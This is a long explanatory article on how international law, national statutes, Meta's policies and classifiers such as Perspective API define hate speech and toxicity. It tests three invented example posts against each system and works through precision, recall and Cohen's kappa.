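# How laws and platforms define hate speech and toxicity, and what moderation models learn to flag as a result

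## One post, three questions: is it illegal, against the rules, or toxic?

Hate speech is speech that attacks people because of a group they belong to, such as a race, religion or nationality. Its exact scope depends on who defines it. Legislatures ban some hate speech, social media companies write their own rules against it, and engineers build software to detect it in new posts. Toxicity is a related category that engineers created for moderation tools. It covers rude or disrespectful comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion, even if they don't mention any group.

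Someone who asks whether a post is "hate speech" may be asking whether it breaks a law, whether it breaks the platform's rules, or whether a model scores it as toxic or hateful.

Whether a post is illegal depends on the country, and the same words can be lawful in one and criminal in another. The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) defines illegal content as information that does not comply with EU law or with the law of any member state, provided that the national law complies with EU law. There is no agreed international legal definition of hate speech. *Understanding hate speech*, from the United Nations, distinguishes the UN's broad working definition from the narrower category that international human rights law prohibits, which is incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Incitement is speech meant or likely to move others to such acts or attitudes, and much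 hateful speech does not meet that standard. *Special considerations for hate speech*, guidance from the UN refugee agency UNHCR, warns that freedom of expression protects much hate speech "even if it is deeply offensive".

Platform rules are a private matter between a company and its users. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, forbids direct attacks on people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race or religion. A note at the end of the policy directs EU users who think a post breaks their country's hate speech law to file a separate legal removal request. The Digital Services Act also requires a platform that acts on users' notices to distinguish, in its yearly report, between actions it took on the basis of law and those it took under its own terms.

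The answer to the third question, whether a post is toxic, is a number. It comes from a classifier, a model that assigns a text to a category, usually based on a score. The best known in this field is Perspective API, a free tool that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, which returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw has scheduled its closure for the end of 2026, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition doesn't refer to the law or to protected characteristics.

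Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) point out in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that the same utterance can be legally protected, removable under a platform's policy, and labeled "toxic" in one dataset but "non-toxic" in another, even when every party applies its own definition consistently.

Three invented posts make the differences easier to follow:

- Post A: "Refugees are filth."
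- Post B: "You are an idiot. Nobody wants you here."
- Post C: a calm statement that members of a named religion should be barred from public office.

Post A names a group. Post B insults one person and mentions no group. Post C proposes taking a political right away from people because of their faith, but it contains no insult.

### The parts of a definition

Most definitions of hate speech combine the same few parts. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions from research papers, platform policies, official documents and two chatbots into 14 building blocks. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that included a criminal lawyer and a communication scientist, uses five criteria. To compare laws with platform rules and datasets, it is enough to ask whom a definition protects, what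 conduct counts, whether the speaker must have intended something, whether some effect must be likely, and which contexts excuse the speech. Lawyers call each condition of an offence an element. All the elements must be present, so a post that meets three out of four is not an offence.

Lists of protected groups differ even between neighbouring countries. Khurana and colleagues note that a system built to support Belgian law would have to treat language as a protected characteristic, while one built for the Netherlands would not. A definition may also cover only groups with less power in society, or cover dominant groups under stricter conditions, for example by counting calls for violence against them but not insults. Melis and colleagues advise against making "protected group" the defining test, because readers then need a second definition, which varies by culture and law. Most definitions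 agree that the target must be people. The United Nations' working definition excludes speech about states, religious leaders and tenets of faith, and Meta's policy distinguishes people from concepts and institutions. Post C meets this condition because it refers to the members of a religion rather than the religion itself.

Attacks can range from insults and dehumanising comparisons to calls for exclusion or violence, but they have to be connected to the group. Khurana and colleagues give the example of "They should lock you up!", which is threatening but does not count as hate speech under their criteria, even if the person addressed belongs to a minority. It would count if it included a slur for that minority, because the slur ties the threat to the person's membership of the group. In the taxonomy of Melis and colleagues, hate speech without the reference to shared group characteristics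 is merely offensive language.

Doubt about what a speaker meant helps the speaker in a prosecution for incitement but can hurt them under Meta's rules. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), which tries to turn EU law on incitement into a labelling task, takes part of its definition of "inciting" from German case law, under which the speech must be "objectively capable and subjectively intended" to create or intensify a hostile attitude towards the group. A prosecutor who cannot show that intention cannot prove the offence. Meta considers intention mainly when deciding whether to excuse a post. Users may repeat a slur to condemn it, or apply it to themselves, as long as their purpose is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post.

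A rule that requires a likely effect does not usually require proof of harm. Khurana and colleagues explain that even in criminal law, words need only be liable to incite hatred, violence or discrimination. Meta applies a similar test to attacks on ideas and beliefs linked to a protected group. It forbids these attacks only where they would probably contribute to discrimination, intimidation or imminent physical harm against members of that group. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* of hate speech, observe that the text of a post often gives no basis for judging either effect or intent. They therefore prefer a definition based on content and form, which suits the software better than the law.

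Short summaries tend to omit the contexts in which otherwise banned speech is excused. Meta's list includes satire, news reporting, condemnation and, more surprisingly, some gender-based cursing after a romantic break-up. Dutch law gives politicians extra but not unlimited latitude in public debate. The sentence in Post C might come from a candidate, a satirist or a historian paraphrasing an old decree, and some definitions distinguish between the three.

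### From a written definition to a flag

Moderation systems usually start with a written definition, which is turned into a labelling guideline, a set of annotated examples, a trained classifier, and finally a threshold that triggers an action. The meaning of "hateful" or "toxic" can shift at every step. Large companies build their systems in roughly this way. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), for example, describes OpenAI's moderation model as a classifier built from fixed categories, labelling instructions and quality control.

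How a post is judged can depend on what the written definition leaves out. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted the words in four platforms' moderation policies and found 3,014 for Bluesky, 9,412 for X, 10,643 for TikTok and 26,298 for Meta. More than 21,000 of Meta's words cover enforcement details, and fewer than 2,000 describe the categories. Research datasets often start from much shorter definitions. Khurana and colleagues compared the definitions behind 20 English-language datasets and found none that specified whether the speaker's identity matters.

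The labelling guideline is the set of written instructions that annotators follow when they label examples. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "and" likely to make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotators' scheme joined these conditions with "or", so a rude remark that would drive nobody away counts as toxic under the scheme that produced the training labels but not under the published definition. A guideline also determines whether annotators must apply one written rule or may report their own opinion, and those two instructions can produce different labels for the same post.

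To build a set of annotated examples, someone has to choose the posts, recruit annotators and decide what to do when they disagree. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) describes how Perspective handled disagreement. If three out of ten annotators found a comment toxic, the comment entered training with a value of 0.3, whereas a majority vote would have labelled it "not toxic". Giving annotators a definition does not guarantee that they will agree. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) reports an early experiment with messages about the European refugee crisis, in which one of two groups of internet users was shown a definition. Those who saw it moved their opinions part of the way towards it, but reliability did not improve and was very low overall. Ross, Rist and colleagues concluded that annotators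 need more detailed instructions.

During training, the classifier learns which patterns of wording went with each of these labels, and it then applies those patterns to new posts. It usually never receives the definition, so a habit the annotators shared will reappear in its scores whether or not the definition supports it. Context can also be lost at this stage. Perspective scores a short text without the speaker, the person addressed or the earlier conversation, so Post B would get the same score as a joke between old friends and as part of a campaign against a newcomer. A newer kind of system, the policy-reading model, is a language model that receives the definition with each post and is instructed to apply it. This removes the dependence on one fixed set of labels, but the model still has to interpret the text.

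The last step turns a score into a decision. A threshold is the score above which a platform acts, whether by removing the post, reducing its visibility or referring it to a person. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* how classifiers sort posts into those to leave up, take down or send for human review. Under the same definition, a post that scores 0.7 comes down if the threshold is 0.6 and stays up if it is 0.9. Hartmann and colleagues show that Perspective's score corresponds to neither severity nor annotator agreement, even though the model was trained on the share of annotators who objected to each comment. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that a post is fairly severe or that 70% of people would object to it.

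Meta gave a public example of this last step in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence" before taking content down. He called it a trade-off in which the filters would catch less bad material but also remove fewer posts by mistake. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* notes that press coverage at the time focused on the end of fact-checking in the United States and on the looser policies. The threshold change drew less attention, but such a change alters what users can say in practice even where the written rule stays the same.

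### Measuring errors and agreement

The Digital Services Act obliges platforms that use automated moderation to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Plain accuracy is a poor indicator when violations are rare. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts and judged 2.7% of them unsafe under the platform's rules, which cover sexual and violent material as well as intolerance. A system that flagged nothing would have classified 97.3% of those posts correctly.

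Researchers therefore report two other figures. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the system was right to flag. Recall is the share of posts it should have flagged that it did flag. Take 1,000 posts of which 30 break a rule, and a classifier that flags 40 posts, 24 of them correctly. Its precision is 24/40, or 0.60, and its recall is 24/30, or 0.80. Now raise the threshold so that it flags only 20 posts, 18 of them correctly. Precision rises to 0.90 and recall falls to 0.60. Wrongful flags have dropped from 16 to 2, while missed violations have doubled from 6 to 12. People who worry about over-removal will prefer the second setting and people who worry about abuse going unanswered will prefer the first, and no calculation settles which of them is right. (Many papers fold the two figures into one, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean: 0.69 at the first setting and 0.72 at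 the second.)

Real moderation systems can be at one extreme of the trade-off between precision and recall. On the random Bluesky posts, the platform's own moderation service, which combines automated tools and human moderators, had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. The researchers judged every post it labelled to be a violation, but it missed about seven in eight of the violations they identified.

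Both measures presuppose a set of correct answers, which in practice means labels from people. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each label 100 comments and each call 20 of them hateful. They agree on 12 hateful comments and 72 harmless ones, so their observed agreement is 0.84. If they had labelled at random in the same proportions, they would both say "hateful" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "harmless" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so their chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The two researchers who independently labelled the full set of 4,000 Bluesky posts reached a kappa of 0.813, which is high for this kind of work. However, both co-wrote the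 study and were not hired annotators.

Kappa measures consistency, but annotators can be consistent and still answer a different question from the one that matters to someone who later uses their labels. Two people who apply Bluesky's rules to Post A may agree every time, and a classifier trained on their labels may reproduce them with high precision and recall, even if no one considered whether the post is illegal in Germany.

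## What legal definitions require

A lawyer deciding whether Post A is illegal in Germany checks it against each element of the offence. Countries disagree about almost every element, so a post may be lawful in two countries for different reasons. Much of the vocabulary they share comes from two United Nations treaties of the 1960s.

### The international threshold

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) obliges states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" where it "constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". The speaker has to advocate hatred, and the advocacy has to push an audience towards one of the three results, so contempt for a group is not enough on its own. The article does not list sex, sexual orientation or disability. It also lets each state choose the form of the prohibition. OHCHR's *Report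 of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) notes that many countries treat incitement as a crime, while some use only civil law.

The second treaty, the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (1965), covers more conduct than the first but fewer groups. Its Article 4 obliges states to punish the spreading of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred, as well as incitement to racial discrimination and to violence against people of another race, colour or ethnic origin. The article does not mention religion. Under its wording, spreading such ideas can be punishable even if they were unlikely to influence anyone. States must act with "due regard" to other human rights, including free expression, and some governments relied on those rights to limit the obligations they accepted. The United States refused any obligation to restrict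 speech that its constitution protects. Japan accepted the duty to punish only as far as its constitutional guarantee of free expression allows.

Neither treaty explains how a court should recognise incitement. In 2011 and 2012 OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, brought together some 45 experts to work on the problem, and they adopted the Rabat Plan of Action in the Moroccan capital in October 2012. They described a double failure. States were leaving real incitement unprosecuted, and at the same time they were using vague incitement laws against members of minorities. The experts proposed a six-part test for criminal cases:

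- Context: the social and political conditions in which the speaker made and spread the statement.
- Speaker: the person's position or status, especially in the eyes of the audience.
- Intent: negligence and recklessness are not sufficient.
- Content and form: how direct and provocative the speech was, and what style and arguments it used.
- Extent: how public and how frequent the speech was, how many people it reached, and whether they had the means to act on it.
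- Likelihood, including imminence: a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting actual action against the group.

A statement must meet all six parts of the Rabat Plan's test to amount to a crime, according to a summary from Faith4Rights (2022), a project on religion and human rights. The UN gives its field staff the same guidance, which the Carter Center reproduces in its database of election standards. However, the Rabat Plan is advice from experts, and several of the laws compared below allow national courts to convict on less.

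The UN's 2019 working definition of hate speech is much wider than these legal definitions. It covers any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. It does not require any particular intent or likely effect, and its list of identities is open-ended. This breadth is reasonable for a definition meant to guide prevention work, which needs to start well before anyone commits a crime. Post A meets the definition. *HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) notes that computer scientists widely follow it. A dataset built on it will contain a lot of speech that Article 20(2) does not require any state to prohibit.

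### The elements side by side

The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to make certain racist and xenophobic conduct punishable under their own criminal law, with a maximum sentence of at least one to three years in prison. The decision covers only particularly serious cases and states that full harmonisation is not currently possible because legal traditions differ too much.

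Germany's main provision is § 130 of its Criminal Code, called "incitement of masses" in the official English translation from the legal publisher juris. In England and Wales, Part III of the Public Order Act 1986, *Racial Hatred*, creates offences of stirring up hatred on grounds of race, and a later Part 3A adds separate offences for religion and sexual orientation. Scotland replaced the main race offences with its own law in April 2024. Section 319 of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) contains several hate propaganda offences. The most important for ordinary posts is the wilful promotion of hatred, in subsection 2.

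Japan passed an act in 2016 against discriminatory speech towards people of foreign origin. The United States has no hate speech offence, so its row in the table gives the constitutional limit on punishing people for advocating violence or lawbreaking.

| Law | Protected groups | Conduct | Intent | Required effect | Defences and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant, Art. 20(2), read with the Rabat test | National, racial, religious | Advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement | Yes; recklessness is not enough | Reasonable probability of action against the group | Any restriction must be lawful, necessary and proportionate |
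| Racial discrimination convention, Art. 4(a) | Race, colour, ethnic origin | Spreading ideas of racial superiority or hatred; inciting discrimination or violence | Not stated | Not stated | "Due regard" to other rights |
| EU Framework Decision, Art. 1 | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | Publicly inciting violence or hatred; condoning, denying or grossly trivialising certain international crimes | Yes | For denial, likely incitement; for all offences, states may require likely public disorder or threatening, abusive or insulting conduct | General safeguard for free expression |
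| Germany, § 130(1) | National, racial, religious and ethnic groups; "sections of the population" | Inciting hatred; calling for violent or arbitrary measures; violating human dignity by insult or defamation | Yes | Suited to disturbing the public peace | None in subsection 1; education, art, research and reporting under other subsections |
| England and Wales, race | Colour, race, nationality, ethnic or national origins | Threatening, abusive or insulting words or material | Intent to stir up hatred, or else likely effect | Likely hatred, if there is no proof of intent | Private dwellings; lack of awareness; reports of Parliament and courts |
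| England and Wales, religion and sexual orientation | Religious belief or lack of it; sexual orientation | Threatening words or material | Intent to stir up hatred | None | Express protection for criticism and ridicule of religion |
| Canada, s. 319(2) | Race or colour; religion; ethnic or national origin; sex; gender identity or expression; sexual orientation; age; disability | Promoting hatred outside private conversation | Wilful | None | Truth; reasonable belief on a matter of public interest; pointing out hatred in order to remove it |
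| United States, *Brandenburg* limit | None; the limit is the same for all targets | Advocacy of force or lawbreaking | Directed to imminent lawless action | Likely to produce it | The First Amendment itself |
| Japan, 2016 Act | Lawful residents of foreign origin and their descendants | Speech inciting their exclusion, including threats and serious insults | Purpose of encouraging discriminatory feelings | None | None needed, as there is no penalty |

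### Groups and conduct

Of these criminal laws, Germany's has the most open list of groups. "Sections of the population" can include refugees or disabled people. According to the explanatory notes to a bill published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, § 130 requires a reference to part of the domestic population, so it does not cover abuse aimed only at people abroad. Canada's list is closed and does not include refugees. The English race offence covers nationality and citizenship but has no category for immigration status. Japan's act protects only people of foreign origin who live in the country lawfully, which leaves out many asylum seekers as well as minorities of Japanese origin, such as the Ainu.

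Courts also have to decide how strong a feeling must be before it counts as hatred. Canada's leading case is *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), in which a secondary school teacher in Alberta had taught his pupils antisemitic conspiracy theories. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the offence by four votes to three as a reasonable limit on free expression. It did so partly because it read "hatred" narrowly, as an intense and extreme emotion "clearly associated with vilification and detestation". Section 319 now contains that wording and adds that a statement does not promote hatred "solely because it discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends".

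The same court made a similar distinction for civil law in *Saskatchewan (Human Rights Commission) v. Whatcott* (2013), which concerned flyers attacking homosexuality. The provincial human rights code banned publications that exposed people to hatred, and also those that ridiculed them, belittled them or affronted their dignity. The judges kept the ban on exposing people to hatred and struck out the other. Two of the four flyers in the case violated the remaining ban.

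German law goes further than *Whatcott*. Besides incitement to hatred, § 130 covers insulting or maliciously maligning a group in a way that violates human dignity. German courts interpret a violation of dignity as an attack on the core of someone's personality, for example by treating people as inferior beings with no equal right to live in the community. An ordinary insult to a group does not meet that threshold, but a dehumanising one can be criminal even if it does not call for any action.

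In England and Wales, the law on stirring up hatred differs by the group targeted. The College of Policing tells officers in *Inciting hatred* to consider the offences for race, religion and sexual orientation separately. All three cover threatening words intended to stir up hatred, but only the race offence also covers abusive or insulting words. An insult to an ethnic group can therefore be criminal when the same insult to a religious group is not. English courts treat Jews and Sikhs as ethnic as well as religious groups, so whether an insulting post is criminal can depend on which religion it names.

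### Intent, effect and defences

The Canadian offence applies only to speakers who promote hatred "wilfully", which the court in *Keegstra* took to mean that they either wanted to promote hatred or knew that this was practically certain to result. In an English race case, prosecutors who cannot prove that the speaker intended to stir up hatred can instead show that hatred was likely to be stirred up in all the circumstances. That speaker is still not guilty of the main offence if he neither meant the words to be threatening, abusive or insulting nor realised that they might be. This alternative is easier for prosecutors to satisfy than the Rabat test, which always requires intent. *Whatcott* went further and made the author's intent irrelevant, though only for civil liability. The test there is whether a reasonable person who knew the context would see the publication as exposing the group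 to hatred.

When a law requires a likely effect, that effect may be something other than hatred. Under § 130(1), the speech must be "suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace", which is a test of its potential. Public peace is the main interest the section protects, according to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*. Yet § 130(2), on disseminating hateful content, does not include this condition. Canada similarly makes inciting hatred in a public place an offence under section 319(1) only where a breach of the peace is likely, but its offence of wilfully promoting hatred does not require any effect.

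A defence can prevent a conviction even when the prosecution has proved every element of the offence. In Canada, an accused person who establishes that the statements were true cannot be convicted under section 319(2). England exempts fair and accurate reports of proceedings in Parliament and the courts. Germany's exemption for civic education, art, research and reporting covers the subsections on disseminating content and on Nazi crimes, but not subsection 1. Prosecutions for stirring up hatred in England and Wales, and for the wilful promotion of hatred in Canada, also require the Attorney General's consent, so speech can meet every element of the offence and never come before a judge.

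### The United States

The US Supreme Court has ruled out most of the approaches other countries take to hate speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible "revengeance" at a filmed rally. The court held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. This resembles the last part of the Rabat test, but fewer outcomes count, and making an audience more hostile to a minority is not enough.

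In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the US Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance against symbols that arouse anger or alarm on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. The city had used it to charge one of the teenagers who burned a cross in a Black family's yard. Minnesota's courts had read the ordinance as covering only "fighting words", a type of face-to-face provocation that the constitution does not protect. The Supreme Court still found it unconstitutional because it singled out fighting words on certain subjects. The ordinance therefore failed because it listed protected groups, as hate speech laws elsewhere normally do.

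In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the US Supreme Court applied the principle outside criminal law. The trademark office had refused to register the name of an Asian-American rock band, The Slants, under a rule against disparaging marks. The court unanimously struck down the rule as unconstitutional and confirmed that speech demeaning people on the basis of race or religion is protected. Prosecutors can still charge threats, and states may increase the sentence for an assault when the attacker chose the victim because of race. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a private platform may remove speech that a legislature could not ban.

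### How common online-specific definitions are

Rizwan and colleagues compared the law in 14 countries: Australia, Brazil, China, Colombia, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Russia, South Africa, Sri Lanka, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Researchers answered a fixed set of questions about each country's law, with help from a legal technology expert. Rizwan and colleagues found that every country except the United States regulates hate speech, but only six (43%) have specific definitions for online hate speech. Four countries provide for social or community service as a punishment, and three encourage measures such as counterspeech (replies that challenge a hateful post).

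The 43% figure is uncertain because the paper's introduction applies it to countries that have "regulations" on online hate speech, while its conclusion puts the share with an online definition at a third. The team also chose countries partly because its members knew them well, so the percentages are not global estimates. More importantly, a country without an online definition may still punish online speech. The German offence of disseminating hateful "content" does not depend on the medium, and Canada's code counts electronically recorded words as statements. The more useful finding for anyone building a moderation tool is that these countries do not all share a single definition.

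### What software can see of an offence

A text classifier can usually identify the targeted group and the attack, because both tend to appear in the text. Most of the other legal elements do not. Suppose an anonymous account with 40 followers posts three words on a quiet afternoon, and a well-known local politician posts the same three words the night before a march to a refugee hostel. Under the Rabat test, the posts differ in speaker, context, extent and likelihood of harm, and probably in intent as well. A model that receives only the text would score them alike.

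A platform holds some of the missing information, such as follower counts, earlier posts and the number of shares. But the extent of a post's spread keeps changing after publication, and even a court, which can hear witnesses and question the accused, has to infer intent. A court also resolves doubt in favour of the accused, but a classifier has no such rule unless its designers add one. If they train it only to detect attacks on groups, it will flag many posts for which a prosecutor could never prove the other elements of the offence, such as intent.

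Models can also miss illegal speech. "Meet at the hostel at nine and bring what you need" contains no slur and names no protected group. It could satisfy even *Brandenburg* if a trusted leader sent it to an angry crowd, but a model that looks for hateful wording would probably miss it. Researchers have nevertheless turned the EU Framework Decision into an annotation scheme and § 130 into a logic tree for language models. Platforms that must remove illegal speech also have to judge what is illegal with incomplete evidence.

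### Reforms up to December 2026

A model or guideline can also apply a law that has since changed. Canada has made the most extensive recent changes. The Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026) received royal assent on 18 June and came into force on 18 July. It put the *Keegstra* definition of hatred into the Criminal Code and created an offence of wilfully promoting hatred by displaying certain symbols in public, including the swastika, the SS bolts, the noose and the symbols of listed terrorist entities. It also created a hate crime offence of committing any other federal offence out of hatred. This second offence can carry a much longer sentence, but it does not make otherwise lawful words criminal.

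The dispute was mostly about Parliament's repeal of a defence for religious opinion. Until July, people accused of wilfully promoting hatred could defend themselves by showing that they had expressed, in good faith, an opinion on a religious subject or based on a religious text. In *Canada passes hate crime bill after repeal of religious texts defence* (2026), Colsy reports faith leaders' warnings that Christians who cite scripture on sexual morality could face prosecution. Lawyers and civil liberties organisations had also urged the Senate, without success, to protect religious expression, according to *Bill C-9* (2026), a commentary by CCCC, an association of Christian charities.

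The act clarifies that people may make religious, political or scientific statements on matters of public interest if they do not wilfully promote hatred. This protects less than the old defence, which could protect even someone who met every element of the offence. The clarification covers only people who lacked the intention to promote hatred, and they were never guilty. The danger to preachers therefore depends on whether courts continue to read "wilfully" and "hatred" strictly. The reform keeps both strict readings and the requirement of the Attorney General's consent.

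Australia has lowered the level of intent required for the federal crime of urging violence against a protected group. Prosecutors previously had to prove that the speaker intended the violence to occur, but under the Criminal Code Amendment (Hate Crimes) Act 2025, in force since February 2025, it is enough that the speaker was reckless about whether it would. The act also made it an offence to threaten violence against such groups and extended protection to sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, intersex status and disability. In January 2026, after the December 2025 attack on a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach, parliament passed a second law that allows the government to ban hate groups. The government had also drafted an offence of promoting racial hatred but dropped it for lack of Senate support. Australia's new federal speech offences remain tied to violence, unlike Canada's section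 319.

Germany has expanded § 130 in stages. *Öffentliches Billigen von Völkerrechtsverbrechen und anderen Straftaten*, a briefing by Trips-Hebert for the Bundestag's research service, describes an offence added in December 2022. It covers publicly condoning, denying or grossly trivialising genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, if the statement is suited both to inciting hatred or violence and to disturbing the public peace. The official English translation still lacks this offence, so anyone who copies that translation into a prompt or labelling guideline will omit it.

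Two further changes had been proposed in bills by autumn 2026. The Bundestag notice *Bundesrat will Leugnung von Israels Existenzrecht bestrafen* (2026), published on 27 August, reports that the chamber of state governments proposed making it an offence under § 130 to deny Israel's right to exist. *Strafrechtsverschärfung* (Rath, 2026) reported on 5 October that the federal government wanted people sentenced to at least a year in prison under § 130 to risk losing the right to stand for election.

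### Broad or narrow statutes

Supporters of broad laws argue that hatred causes harm long before violence is imminent. The majority in *Keegstra* reasoned that hate propaganda humiliates its targets, drives them out of public life and can gradually win over people who would never answer a direct call to attack. A law that applies only when lawless action is imminent does not address these harms. The case for Canada's new act was partly similar. In Department of Justice Canada's *Canada’s stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026), the justice minister, Sean Fraser, pointed to rising hate and to communities that had called for stronger protection.

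The main argument for narrower definitions is that authorities can misuse broad ones. OHCHR warns that broader definitions of incitement leave more room for arbitrary enforcement, and the Rabat experts saw vague laws used against the minorities they were supposed to protect. A UN special rapporteur on free expression urged states to define prohibited speech strictly and criminalise it only in the gravest situations.

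Both sides can cite the Rabat findings, since the experts complained of both unpunished incitement and abusive prosecutions. But they blamed the scarcity of cases largely on victims' lack of legal help, awareness of their rights or trust in the courts, and on missing or inadequate laws. New or reworded laws would address only the last of these problems. A country that already has an incitement offence but rarely uses it is unlikely to protect minorities much better by widening the wording. *Keegstra* remains a good argument for covering some speech that falls short of a call to violence, provided the threshold for hatred stays as high as the court set it.

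### Posts A, B and C before three legal systems

All three posts are lawful in the United States. Post A ("Refugees are filth") demeans a group but doesn't urge anyone to do anything, let alone immediately. Post B ("You are an idiot. Nobody wants you here.") is an insult without a threat, and it can hardly count as fighting words because the two people are not face to face. Post C, the calm proposal to bar members of a religion from public office, is political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. Arguing for the proposal is lawful even though a law that carried it out would be unconstitutional.

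In Germany, Post A is probably a crime. Refugees living in the country are a section of the population, and calling human beings filth denies their equal worth, so the dignity offence in § 130 seems to apply. In 2016, a Dresden court fined Lutz Bachmann, the founder of the anti-Islam movement Pegida, for Facebook comments that called refugees "cattle" and "scum". A defence lawyer would still ask whether the post referred to refugees in Germany and whether it was a quotation or satire.

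Post B falls outside § 130 because it attacks one person for reasons unrelated to membership in a group. It may still be illegal, because Germany punishes ordinary insults under § 185 of the Criminal Code, usually at the victim's request.

Post C is the hardest to decide under German law. Excluding believers from office would violate the constitution, and a prosecutor could describe the proposal as a call for "arbitrary measures". A conviction is unlikely if the post is calm in tone and asks only for a change in the law. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned convictions over posters that announced a campaign to send foreigners back, because the lower courts had not ruled out readings that did not violate human dignity. A conviction would be more likely if the post demanded that serving officials be removed by force.

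A Canadian court would probably not convict anyone for any of the three posts. Post A targets refugees, who are not on the list of protected groups. A prosecutor could try to show that readers would understand the word as a reference to a particular ethnic or national group. In *R. v. Krymowski* (2005), which arose from a protest outside a motel that housed Roma refugee claimants, the trial judge acquitted the protesters because there was no proof that "Gypsies" meant Roma, and the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Even if the prosecutor could show this, a single abusive sentence would be weak evidence of a wilful attempt to promote hatred. Post B does not target a group. Post C names a protected group but expresses no vilification or detestation, so it does not meet the definition of the offence, with or without the religious defence that was removed in July 2026.

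## What platform rules prohibit

Platforms, including Meta, ban some speech that is lawful in most countries and leave up some that is a crime where their users live. Meta's rules depend mostly on the wording of a post, and moderators rarely have to establish what the speaker intended or how an audience would react. Platform rules are therefore easier to turn into software than criminal statutes. They also draw finer distinctions than most statutes, and companies can rewrite them without legislative approval.

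### How Meta's rule works

Meta prohibits "direct attacks against people — rather than concepts or institutions" on the basis of ten protected characteristics: race, caste, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. "Muslims are stupid" breaks this rule, while "Islam is stupid" normally does not. Meta protects age only when a post mentions it together with one of the ten, and gives occupation some protection in the same way. It also treats certain local words as stand-ins for a protected group, so a post can break the rule without naming the group.

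An attack on a belief breaks Meta's rule if it is likely enough to harm the believers. To judge this, Meta looks for signs such as an election, an ongoing conflict or recent violence against the believers, and it sometimes considers whether the speaker holds a position of authority. These signs resemble the context and speaker parts of the Rabat test. Meta enforces this part of the policy only when it has additional information or context.

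The policy sorts attacks on people into two tiers. Tier 1 covers comparisons to animals, pathogens or "subhumanity", and allegations that a group's members are sexual predators or violent criminals. It also covers slurs, hopes that people will die or fall ill, mockery of hate crimes, and stereotypes that have historically accompanied violence, such as Holocaust denial or the claim that Jewish people control the media. Tier 2 covers insults about character, intelligence, ugliness or dirtiness, some kinds of swearing, statements that a group makes the speaker sick, and calls for exclusion, whether general ("No X allowed!"), political, economic or social.

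Being a refugee, migrant, immigrant or asylum seeker is not one of Meta's ten protected characteristics. Meta protects these groups only "from the most severe attacks", which it classes as Tier 1, so its rules prohibit calling refugees cockroaches but not calling them stupid. Meta also allows criticism of immigration policy.

Tier 1 also leaves out groups "described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes" and groups that make up less than half of a larger one. A user may compare the men convicted of a particular attack to animals, but may not say the same of everyone from their country. The half-group test is hard to apply because few posts state a proportion.

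Besides the general exceptions for satire, condemnation and reporting, Meta has written several exceptions into the prohibitions themselves. Users may argue for keeping one sex out of certain toilets, sports or schools, and for limiting military, police and teaching jobs by gender. They may also argue for limiting the same jobs by sexual orientation if they base the argument on religious beliefs. They may call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, but not because of their race or religion.

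### The revision of January 2025

Most of those exceptions date from January 2025, when Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". The table compares the December 2024 text with its replacement.

| Subject | December 2024 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons to animals, pathogens or "subhumanity" | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Comparisons to filth or faeces | Tier 1 | Gone from Tier 1; "dirtiness" is a Tier 2 insult |
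| Comparisons to objects | Tier 1, including women as property and transgender people as "it" | Gone, except comparing Black people to farm equipment |
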